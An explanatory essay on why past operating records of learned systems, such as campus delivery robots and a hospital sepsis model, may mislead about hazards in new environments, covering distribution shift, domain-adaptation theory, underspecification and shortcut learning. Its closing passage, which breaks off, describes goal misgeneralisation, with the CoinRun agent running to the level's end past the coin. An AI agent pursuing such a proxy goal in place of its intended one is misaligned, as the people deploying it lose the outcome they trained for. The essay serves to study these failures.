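# Why past operating data may not predict the hazards of learning systems deployed in new environments

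## What an operating record is and what it is asked to predict

An operating record is everything recorded about a system in use, including the hours or miles it ran, its errors, its accidents and its near misses. Engineers and regulators use such records to predict how safe a system will be. This is harder for a learned system, whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Even if the record is long and clean, the prediction can be badly wrong when the system moves to a new environment.

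Suppose a company runs forty small delivery robots on a university campus. In three years they make 600,000 deliveries. A few robots get stuck on kerbs, and no one is hurt. The company then sends the same robots, with the same software, to the old centre of a port city, which has trams, steep lanes, loading bays and a street market on Saturdays. It wants to use the 600,000 deliveries as evidence that the robots will be safe there too.

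A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. If the robots' software cannot recognise an approaching tram, that is a hazard from their first day in the city. A failure is one occasion on which the system does something it should not. A robot that stops on the tram track for ten seconds has failed, even if no tram comes. Failures with a common cause belong to one failure mode. For example, several robots might stop on the track because their software mistakes the paving around the rails for a pavement. A failure becomes an incident only when someone notices and records it. If a robot stops on the track in an empty street and the log shows a normal delivery, there was a failure but no incident.

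Exposure is the amount of use over which failures could have occurred. The robots' exposure is 600,000 deliveries, none of which involved trams.

Engineers count the opportunities to fail by dividing operation into scenarios, short stretches such as the crossing of one street. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time, each scene being a snapshot of the surroundings and everything that moves in them. The paper also explains that the operational domain includes both the conditions in which a system is supposed to work and how often each one occurs. A campus and a city may both have cyclists, but if a robot meets one at every fiftieth crossing on the campus and at every third crossing in the city, they are two different domains.

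With this in hand, it is possible to write down what the company wants from its record. Call the distribution of scenarios on the campus P_A and the distribution in the city P_B. For each of them there is a probability that the robot fails in a scenario picked at random:

X_A = Pr(failure | P_A) and X_B = Pr(failure | P_B).

The 600,000 deliveries are evidence about X_A, but the company wants to know X_B. It probably also wants to know how the robots will fail, which it cannot learn from either number. A failure rate counts stuck wheels and collisions together, and a record with no trams in it does not help predict what the robots will do in front of one.

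### How safety engineers use experience

Conventional safety engineers try to list a system's hazards before anyone uses it, rather than waiting for an operating record. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes the usual order of work. Engineers begin with hazard analysis, looking for what could go wrong and why, and then assess the risk of each hazard. The entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This definition lets engineers compare a rare reactor meltdown and a common car crash on one scale. After assessing the risks, they devise safeguards, write safety requirements, design the system, test it against the requirements and monitor it in service.

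In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, gives the example of a truck on a freeway when another vehicle cuts in from the left. The truck could hit something with its front, rear or side, or leave the road. The possible harms range from physical damage to death, and the acceptable risk of death is one in 100 million hours. From this analysis, engineers derive safeguards, such as a minimum following distance, and then requirements for the brakes, the steering and the accuracy of the sensors.

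Engineers use experience in this process mostly as a source of numbers. For example, they find by analysis that a brake valve can stick, then learn how often it does from the service history of ten thousand such valves.

Standards also allow operating experience to replace part of the development work, in what engineers call a "proven in use" argument. For example, a plant operator may want to use a familiar pressure sensor in a safety system, although nobody has assessed it under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Under the 61508 Association's industry guidance, *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), the operator needs, among other things, recorded hours in use, data that separate safe failures from dangerous ones, a history of firmware revisions and evidence that the new application is "clearly comparable" with the old. The association calls these requirements "very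 demanding".

Under Part 7 of the standard, field experience with a component counts only if its specification has not changed, ten systems have run in different applications, and there are 100,000 operating hours and at least one year of service. These figures come from the 2000 text, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009). ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, also accepts field experience, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes as an exceptional alternative to the full development process. The manufacturer must show an incident rate below a limit that ranges from 1,000 per billion hours at the lowest safety level to one per billion hours at the highest.

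Proven-in-use arguments suit valves and relays. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) explains that many influences cause such a part to fail, including its material, load and use, so each part fails at a random moment but failures across many parts follow a regular pattern. If next year's load resembles last year's, the pattern of failures will be similar too. Most of these arguments rely on a Poisson process, a model in which failures occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. The model does not account for ageing, so it works as long as wear and use stay roughly the same. When they change slowly, an engineer who inspects the part has time to notice.

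Software does not wear out. Its design faults are present from the start and cause failures only when particular inputs trigger them. Schäbe and Braband picture all possible input sequences as a space with a small region where the software gives wrong outputs. How often the software fails depends on how often its environment produces sequences in that region, so a failure rate describes the software and its environment together.

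One example is the Ariane 5 rocket. Its engineers reused an entire navigation subsystem from Ariane 4 and tested it less because of its operating history. But Ariane 5 flew a different path, with greater horizontal acceleration. On the test flight of 4 June 1996, this produced a number that the software could not convert, the main and back-up computers both crashed, and the flight failed. The failure did not involve worn parts or software trained on data.

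A component can also have a long operating record that contains no evidence about one of its functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a self-test routine that detects hardware faults. If no hardware fault occurs during the recorded period, the routine has never had to detect one, so it does not qualify as proven in use, however many hours the device has run. The text also notes that a failure harmless in one context may be critical for safety in another. A robot's ten-second stop is a nuisance on a campus path but dangerous on a tram line.

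### What differs when a component is learned

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) treats "proven in use" as an acceptable route for learned components, on the same strict terms as for other software. The program file and the chip must be exactly the same as before, and there must be a long history of use, for example a year or more under IEC 61508. A trained network can easily meet the first of those terms if nobody changes its parameters, but its specification is a problem.

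Engineers can check an ordinary software component against a written specification of what it should do, even for inputs that have never come up. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for "recognise a pedestrian". As the National Academies point out, the developers' training examples serve as the specification instead. They are always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera images and readings from a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance.

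Between training examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness. The right response to an input between two examples should lie between the responses that those examples prescribe, and the network should give it. Dietterich proposes to check this for a trained network f and two neighbouring examples x₁ and x₂. The test compares the network's output f(αx₁ + (1−α)x₂) with the straight-line value αf(x₁) + (1−α)f(x₂) for every α between 0 and 1. If the largest gap is small, the network behaves well between those two examples. Dietterich notes that the computation may not scale to large networks. It also has to interpolate between meaningful quantities, such as the speed and position of a car, because blending the pixels of two photographs usually doesn't produce an image of a possible scene.

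The check does not cover inputs that lie outside the examples altogether, and the National Academies state plainly that a learned model cannot be trusted on them. It is also hard to tell which inputs are outside. Every image is far from every other image when compared pixel by pixel, and many development teams train on data collected for a different purpose, so no clear boundary guided the collection.

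Learning theory, the mathematical study of when a trained model will work on new inputs, guarantees roughly that a model that makes few errors on a large enough sample will very probably make few errors on further inputs from the same distribution. The guarantee does not cover distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in past data and those that come later. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, points out that if the inputs in real operation concentrate in a region that the training data cover poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large. Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average error, so a model can have an excellent average score and still get one rare situation wrong every time. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because the statistical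 assumptions behind them discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

It is much harder to establish that operating conditions are "clearly comparable" for a learning system. An engineer can list the conditions that matter for a pressure sensor: temperature, pressure, vibration and the fluid in the pipe. Nobody has such a list for a network that steers a robot by camera, because nobody chose which features of the image it would use. Two streets that look alike to the company's engineers may differ in the features the network uses.

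Retraining makes it harder to build a long operating record. New kinds of object keep appearing in open environments, and the National Academies want developers to collect data on them and retrain the system. Yet Schäbe and Braband hold that engineers usually have to treat a component as a different one after fixing a bug in it. A system that is retrained every month never accumulates a year of unchanged service.

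### Four conditions for using a record

Older standards already contain most of what the delivery company would have to establish. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, experience with existing software counts towards its safety only if the version is identical, the pattern of inputs is similar and there is an effective system for reporting failures. Schäbe and Braband derive nearly the same list from the mathematics and remark that these are simply the requirements for a good statistical sample. A learned system needs one more condition, about situations it has not met. That makes four:

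1. Situations occur about as often in the new setting as they did in the old one. This fails when something that was rare or absent becomes common.
2. The system handles situations it has not met in the way it handled those it has. This fails when whatever made its behaviour correct in the old situations is missing from the new ones.
3. Exposure was long enough, and the system is still the same system. This fails when the dangerous situation is too rare to have come up yet, or when an update has changed the behaviour that the record describes.
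4. Failures actually got into the record. This fails when nobody notices them, nobody reports them, or the report omits what would identify the cause.

Estimating a failure rate does not always require the condition on unmet situations. If the city had the same mix of scenarios as the campus, a long clean record would put an upper limit on the overall failure rate, including failures in unmet situations, because those situations would have to be rare. But two places never have exactly the same mix. Predicting which hazards to expect, and not only how many failures, also requires the condition even if the mix stays the same.

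An assessor sees the other conditions only through the recorded data, so poor recording weakens the evidence for all of them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) makes the general point that the fidelity of operating evidence limits the claims it can justify.

A record can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that assessors often reuse an old record whole or discard it. They object that reusing it whole can lead to overconfidence, and that discarding it wastes evidence that was costly to collect. IEC 61508 allows a middle course. According to Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software*, a manufacturer's explanation of the standard, the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and where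 they differ, the claim also needs analysis and testing. For the delivery robots, that would mean treating the campus record as decent evidence about the cameras, weaker evidence about the motors, which now have to climb hills, and no evidence about trams.

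## How a change of environment changes the failure rate

The campus robots' failure rate lumps together many different situations. To see what happens to it in the city, it helps to take them apart again. Sort the scenarios into types, such as an empty path, a crossing with a cyclist and a crossing with a tram. Let p_A(i) be the share of campus scenarios that belong to type i, p_B(i) the share in the city, and f(i) the probability that the robot fails in a scenario of that type. Then

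X_A = Σ p_A(i) · f(i) and X_B = Σ p_B(i) · f(i),

where Σ means adding up over all the types. The software is the same in both places, so for now f(i) is too. The failure rate can still rise, because the city may have more of the scenarios that the robots handle badly.

Take an example with invented numbers and only two types. In ordinary scenarios the system fails once in a million. In one rare type it fails 5% of the time. The rare type makes up 1 in 10 million scenarios in the old place and 1 in 10,000 in the new one. After ten million scenarios in each place, these are the expected counts:

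| | Old place | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Rare scenarios met | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary failures | 10 | 10 |
| Failures in the rare type | 0.05 | 50 |
| All failures per million scenarios | about 1 | about 6 |

With 0.05 failures expected, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.05), or about 95%, and there is a 37% chance that the system never encountered the rare type in the old environment. So its owners will most likely have a record of about ten failures, all of them ordinary, and will expect ten more in the next ten million scenarios, but the new environment will produce about sixty. The first failure of the new kind will come after 200,000 scenarios on average, compared with 200 million in the old environment.

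Nothing in the old record was wrong. And the sixfold rise understates the problem if the rare failures are the more severe ones.

Training tends to produce high failure rates on rare scenarios, like the 5% in the example. The National Academies note that it trades performance on rare cases for performance on common ones. In the example, fixing the rare type completely would lower the old place's failure rate by 5 in a billion, while reducing failures in ordinary scenarios by 1% would lower it by 10 in a billion. For a training process that minimises average error, a small improvement on ordinary scenarios can therefore matter more than eliminating the rare failures.

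### Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the data changes. Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the right answer for it, such as "wait" or "go".

In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, the city has more cyclists, but a robot should still wait for them. In the scenario sum, only the p(i) change.

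In label shift, sometimes called prior probability shift, the frequency of each right answer changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. For example, a hospital might have twice as many pneumonia patients, but their X-rays look like those of pneumonia patients anywhere. Label shift also changes only the p(i), as long as one sorts the scenarios by their right answers.

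In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. Suppose green paving marks the footpath on the campus and the cycle lane in the city. A robot that keeps to the green paving will be wrong once it moves to the city, so f(i) goes up even though its software has not changed. *Distributional shift*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, gives the example of an online shop whose customers abruptly changed their habits during the COVID-19 lockdowns, and notes that concept shift can also be gradual or seasonal.

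In practice, f(i) stays the same under covariate shift only if the scenario types are narrow enough. "A crossing with a cyclist" includes both a student on a dry path at noon and a courier without lights on wet cobbles. If the new city has more of these couriers, the failure rate for the whole type goes up, and an assessor using such broad types will wrongly conclude that the software has got worse. How narrow the types need to be depends on which features the network uses, and the assessor does not know this.

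The National Academies instead sort shifts by cause and name three causes. The first is that the system enters a part of its operational domain that the training data covered poorly. Their examples include a robot that gets drastically worse at grasping objects when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. The second is training in simulation, which developers often need for rare and dangerous situations. A simulated tram is not exactly like a real one, so f(tram) may differ between the simulator and the street. The third is that rare cases become common, as in the worked example. They say this often happens when developers train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and then install it at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

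### Reweighting the old record

If only the mix has changed, there is an obvious correction. The company can count how often each type occurs in the city and give each old failure the weight

w(i) = p_B(i) / p_A(i).

Cyclists are present at one in fifty crossings on the campus and one in three in the city, so each campus failure at a crossing with a cyclist counts as nearly 17 failures. The weighted total of failures, divided by the number of campus scenarios, gives an estimate of the failure rate in the city. The company can get the city frequencies by filming the streets for a few weeks, without sending any robots there.

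This works well for cyclists, who are common in the campus record, but badly for types that the record barely contains. In the worked example, the rare type has a weight of 1,000. There is about a 95% chance that the old record has no failures of that type, in which case there is nothing to multiply and the corrected estimate stays at about 1 failure per million, although the true rate is 6. There is about a 5% chance that the record has one such failure, which then counts as 1,000 and raises the estimate to 101 per million, about 17 times the true rate. The method is correct on average over many imaginary records, but the company has only one, and its estimate will be far off in either case.

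For trams, p_A(i) is zero, so the weight is undefined. A program that computes the weighted total will leave trams out without reporting an error, because the data contain no tram scenarios to weight. This amounts to assuming that the robots never fail in front of a tram. If trams appear in 1 of every 50 city scenarios, they could add anywhere from 0 to 20,000 failures per million scenarios.

Engineers can also watch for a change in the mix once a system is running. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an object classifier that is right 87% of the time and that assessors accept on the assumption that the system will encounter the object only once in 10 hours. At that rate, it makes a mistake about every 77 hours. If encounters rise to one an hour, it makes a mistake about every 8 hours, even though the classifier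 hasn't changed. The paper's monitor counts how often the classifier reports each class and raises an alarm when the frequencies change. But a classifier can report only the classes it was trained on, so if trams weren't among them, the monitor will count trams as buses or walls, or not at all.

### What theory can guarantee

Theorists have tried to prove how much worse a model can get when it moves. The best-known result is due to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to a classifier h that gives yes-or-no answers, with a source domain S, where it was trained, and a target domain T, where it will work:

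ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

The left side is the classifier's error rate in the target domain, which is the quantity of interest. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is its error rate in the source domain. A good record provides an estimate of this term.

The middle term, ½d, measures how different the two domains are for this kind of model. Any two classifiers that the training method could have produced will disagree on some fraction of campus images and some fraction of city images. The largest gap between those two fractions, across all such pairs, is ½d. Differences between the domains that could not affect any of the possible classifiers do not count, which makes this measure smaller and more useful than a general distance between distributions.

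The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates in the source and the target for h*, the single classifier that makes this sum smallest. If λ is large, no classifier of this kind does well in both places, so training on the campus could not have been enough.

In the city, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher in the city than on the campus. On the campus, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) plus the campus error of h*. Adding these up gives the bound.

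The company can estimate the first two terms before it sends any robots to the city. It doesn't need the right answers to estimate the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues propose mixing unlabelled inputs from both domains and training a classifier to tell which domain each came from. The better the classifier does, the further apart the domains are. But λ depends on the right answers in the target domain, which nobody has in advance, so the company has to assume that λ is small. That is probably true for a spam filter, because most people agree on what spam is. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that a meaningful bound needs one term for the difference in inputs and another for the difference in right answers.

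As a source of actual numbers for safety, the bound is close to useless. In the worked example, half the divergence can be as large as the change in frequency of the rare type, about 1 in 10,000. The bound then allows 101 failures per million plus λ, when the true figure is 6. That is with perfect knowledge of both distributions. With samples, the full theorem adds a further term:

4 √((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

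where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. With ten million inputs from each place, 95% confidence and a VC dimension of only 10, this term alone comes to 0.023, or 23,000 failures per million. Modern neural networks are far more flexible than that. So the theorem is better read as a list of what has to be true for a record to carry over.

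Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that some of those assumptions are necessary however clever the method, at least without labelled examples from the target domain. They considered the assumptions that the inputs in the two domains are similar, that some classifier does well in both, and that the shift is a pure covariate shift. If you drop either of the first two, the remaining two do not guarantee success for any algorithm. Covariate shift alone is a weak assumption. It means that a tram calls for the same action everywhere, but this does not help a system learn that action if its training data contain no trams.

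The same paper shows that reweighting can greatly improve learning in one task and badly damage it in another, even when the two tasks look identical in all the data available for training. The company could not tell from its data which of the two it was facing. This result is about using weights to train a model, not about estimating the failure rate of a finished one, but the problem is similar because in both cases the outcome depends on what the data leave out.

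Ben-David and Urner add in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target domain, which are usually cheap to collect and provably help, so it is worth filming the port city first.

### One sepsis model in many hospitals

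Hospitals are a good place to measure the effects of a change of environment, because doctors usually find out later who was ill, whatever the model predicted. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reported an early large test, which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. The best-documented case today is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an American company that makes patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

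Researchers usually score such models by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies with 922,754 patients and got 0.65. One of those studies covered nine hospitals, where scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

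The same model performed very differently in nine places. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more cancer patients. Label shift, a change only in the share of patients with sepsis, cannot explain this by itself. AUROC compares patients who have sepsis with patients who do not, so it stays the same if the share of sepsis patients doubles and nothing else changes. The patients within each group must also have differed between hospitals. A plausible explanation for the worse performance is that a very sick cancer patient without sepsis is harder to tell from a sepsis patient than a healthy person with a broken leg is.

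Some of the gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's probably has causes other than a change of environment. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor and comparison against non-clinical outcome labels may have contributed. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order gets credit for the doctor's work. A model's record can therefore mislead about a new hospital because it already overstated how well the model worked at the old one.

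Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second version of the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86 or better, while the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. The improvement is real, but every site had first fine-tuned the new version on its own past patients, so the result is not evidence that a model can be used at a new site unchanged.

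Even then, the sites could not use the same threshold, the score above which the model raises an alarm. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At thresholds chosen this way, between 13% and 26% of the patients who set off an alarm had sepsis.

Label shift can change the share of alarms that are correct without changing how the model scores any patient. At Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. The model caught 60% of them and correctly stayed silent for 83% of the others, so 13% of its alarms were correct. Suppose the share of patients with sepsis falls to 1.8%, as at MetroHealth in Cleveland, while those two rates and the model's AUROC stay the same. Only about 6% of the alarms would then be correct, and nurses would see more than twice as many false alarms for each real case.

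Some models lose little or no accuracy in a new setting. Epic's index for predicting when a patient will deteriorate had a pooled score of 0.80 at Epic's own sites and 0.79 in the outside studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke University's sepsis model on about 205,000 patient encounters at four community sites, and it scored between 0.906 and 0.960. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* lists results for six models inside and outside their original setting. Several drops are small, such as from 0.91 to 0.90 for a model that reads chest scans and from 0.95 to 0.91 for one that detects prostate cancer. A model for multiple sclerosis lesions scored 0.933 on outside scans when its developers added artificial images to the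 training data, and 0.836 when they did not.

A model's good score at one hospital is some evidence of how it will perform at another. But the Epic and Duke models both scored well where they were developed, and a hospital administrator could not have told from those scores alone which one would keep performing well elsewhere.

### Accuracy on the line

Machine-learning researchers have found a more hopeful pattern by comparing many models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on data like its training data and on data from somewhere else. They then plotted the two accuracies against each other, using the probit transform on both axes to spread out differences near 0% and 100%. On most of the shifts in data they tried, the models fell almost exactly on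 a straight line.

R² measures how closely the points fit the line, and is 1 when every point lies on it. It was 0.996 for 219 models that sorted everyday photographs and were tested on a newly collected set. It was 0.984 for models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. For models tested on wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, it was 0.881 among those first trained on a large general set of images, and only 0.536 among those that were not.

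If this held everywhere, the best model in the old environment would also be the best in the new one, but its failure rate there would still be hard to forecast. The line does not run along the diagonal, so models lose accuracy when they move, and measuring that loss requires testing at least a few of them on labelled data from the new environment. The results also concern ordinary accuracies. On the stretched scale, 95% accuracy is at 1.6 and one failure in a million is at 4.8. Nobody has checked whether the line is still straight that far out, and a test set of some tens of thousands of images is too small to show it.

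Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. In the most striking case, models had to identify which slides of breast tissue contained tumour. Hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently, and models that scored 95% on slides from the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 95% on slides from a new one. Strongly varying the training images narrowed this range but did not eliminate it. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* describes a similar pattern in models that detect heart murmurs. Nine deep networks scored between about 0.82 and 0.90 on recordings like those they were trained on, but their scores diverged sharply on two outside collections.

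Later work has cast doubt on the line itself. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 1,800 models that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. The models were trained on X-rays from four collections and tested on 71,433 images from a fifth. Over all of those images, accuracy in the old and new settings had a correlation of 0.86, so the models fell fairly close to a line. The researchers then searched for a large group of images on which the correlation was as negative as possible, and found 55,000, more than three-quarters of the total, for which it was −0.60. On these images, the models that had been more accurate in the old setting tended to do worse, and the overall upward trend came from the remaining images.

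A search through 71,433 images might turn up a group with any desired property, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one set of models and measured the correlation on others. Random groups of images kept the strong positive correlation, and groups of the hardest images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The search also found very little in some datasets. The largest group it found in a set of sketches was 6% of the images.

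The 55,000 X-rays have something medical in common, since models that did better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But this would have been hard to spot in advance, because one category of pleural findings was nearly as common in all the images (61%) as in the group (68%). As Jarvis reports in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, concluded that the best model on average could be the worst for between 6% and 75% of the new data.

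Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line appears so often because the popular test sets mostly lack the changes that would make shortcuts harmful. Shortcuts are features that go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, and models can learn to rely on them. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the correlation can turn negative when the training data contain wrong labels and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. They also proved a lower bound on a simple linear classifier's error in the new setting under such conditions. Most large collections of real data have both wrong labels and irrelevant features.

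Some researchers have tried to predict a model's accuracy in a new place from unlabelled inputs alone. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods and finds that they fail where groups within the data have a strong spurious correlation between some attribute and the right answer. It then repeats the test separately for each category of object, which removes that correlation, and the predictions become useful again. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.64 and 0.79. These methods can work when models don't rely on a shortcut that breaks in the new place, but a company with only unlabelled pictures of the port city can't be sure whether its robots rely on one.

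## Why learned systems fail in ways the record never showed

Suppose every road on the campus is black asphalt, every footpath is pale paving, and the delivery robots' training data came from the same place. The network could have learned to keep out of places where vehicles drive, or just to keep off asphalt. Both rules give the same decisions throughout every delivery, so 600,000 clean deliveries are equally good evidence for each. In the port city, the tram rails run through pale paving, and a robot that learned the asphalt rule will treat them as a footpath.

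Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns. Training searches a huge set of possible functions for one that makes few errors on the examples. Usually many functions would do, and they differ only on inputs unlike the examples. Even a long, complete and accurate operating record from the same environment can't show which one the system learned, because it covers the same kinds of input as the examples.

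### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on fresh data from the same source. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast with no neural network in it. The number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

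dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D,

where N is the population, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone can catch it, so S is close to N and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts determine this difference and nothing else.

For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both make infections grow by about 10% a day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is 15% with the first pair and 1.5% with the second. The pair a fitting program returns depends on where it starts its search, and more case counts from the first weeks would not help. Epidemiologists solve the problem with outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

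D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, artificially damaged versions of them, and a separate set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings.

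| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Distribution shift causes the drop in average accuracy, while the growing spread between copies indicates underspecification. On pixelated photographs, the spread was more than twenty times as large as on ordinary ones, so one copy might get 17% right and another 22%. The copies' scores on ordinary photographs barely predicted which would do better on damaged ones.

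Even copies with similar scores often gave different answers to the same photograph. For objects in unusual settings, two copies disagreed 51% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Each copy was wrong on about three-quarters of the unusual-setting photographs, so many of these disagreements were probably between two different wrong answers.

The weak link between the copies' scores on ordinary and damaged photographs is compatible with the straight line that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy in old and new settings. Their models ranged from very poor to very good, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models with practically the same ordinary score, for which the line predicts almost no difference in a new setting. A company choosing between two versions of its own product, both with excellent scores, is usually making the kind of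 comparison that D'Amour and colleagues made.

The same study included a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions, which differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave equally trustworthy probabilities on all four familiar camera types, but the trustworthiness of their probabilities clearly differed on the new type. This evidence is weaker than that from ResNet-50 because the new camera supplied only 287 images. Still, a clinic with a familiar camera could not have told from its own results which version it had.

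### Shortcuts

Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell bears from dogs, using photographs in which most of the bears stand in snow and most of the dogs stand on grass. The classifier can score well by detecting snow, which researchers call shortcut learning. If it relies on that shortcut, it will label a husky standing in snow as a bear.

D'Amour and colleagues separate two reasons why a model may rely on a shortcut. Sometimes the shortcut contains information that the model can't get any other way. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photographs didn't show, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink, and every retrained copy will too. In other cases, the photograph contains everything the model needs. For example, a bear may be clearly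 visible in the snow, but if nothing in the data penalises a model for using the snow to identify it, chance can determine whether a particular retrained copy does so.

Their 2020 experiment with BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, shows how much luck can matter. They trained five copies from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times separately. Fine-tuning is a second, smaller round of training, here to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. The 100 finished models did this about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and people's.

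To test whether the models used gender as a shortcut, the researchers compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a woman and about a man. A model that ignores gender should rate both as equally similar to the sentence about the doctor. The researchers calculated the difference for many professions and compared it with the percentage of US workers in each profession who are women. The correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the same kind of correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In both tasks, a model's ordinary score gave little indication of how far it relied on gender.

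Today's much larger models still take shortcuts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on questions that most people find easy. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a well-known riddle when one crucial detail had been changed. The textbook solution is correct nearly everywhere else the riddle appears.

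### Goal misgeneralisation

Some learned systems, such as a robot crossing a city, choose a long series of actions. Developers often train such a system, called an agent, by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the agent a numerical reward when it does well. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to reach something that coincided with the intended goal during training and no longer does. "Goal" here means the outcome that the agent's behaviour reliably produces, whether or not the agent has wishes or plans.

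The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the original experiment. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies skilfully and ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin.

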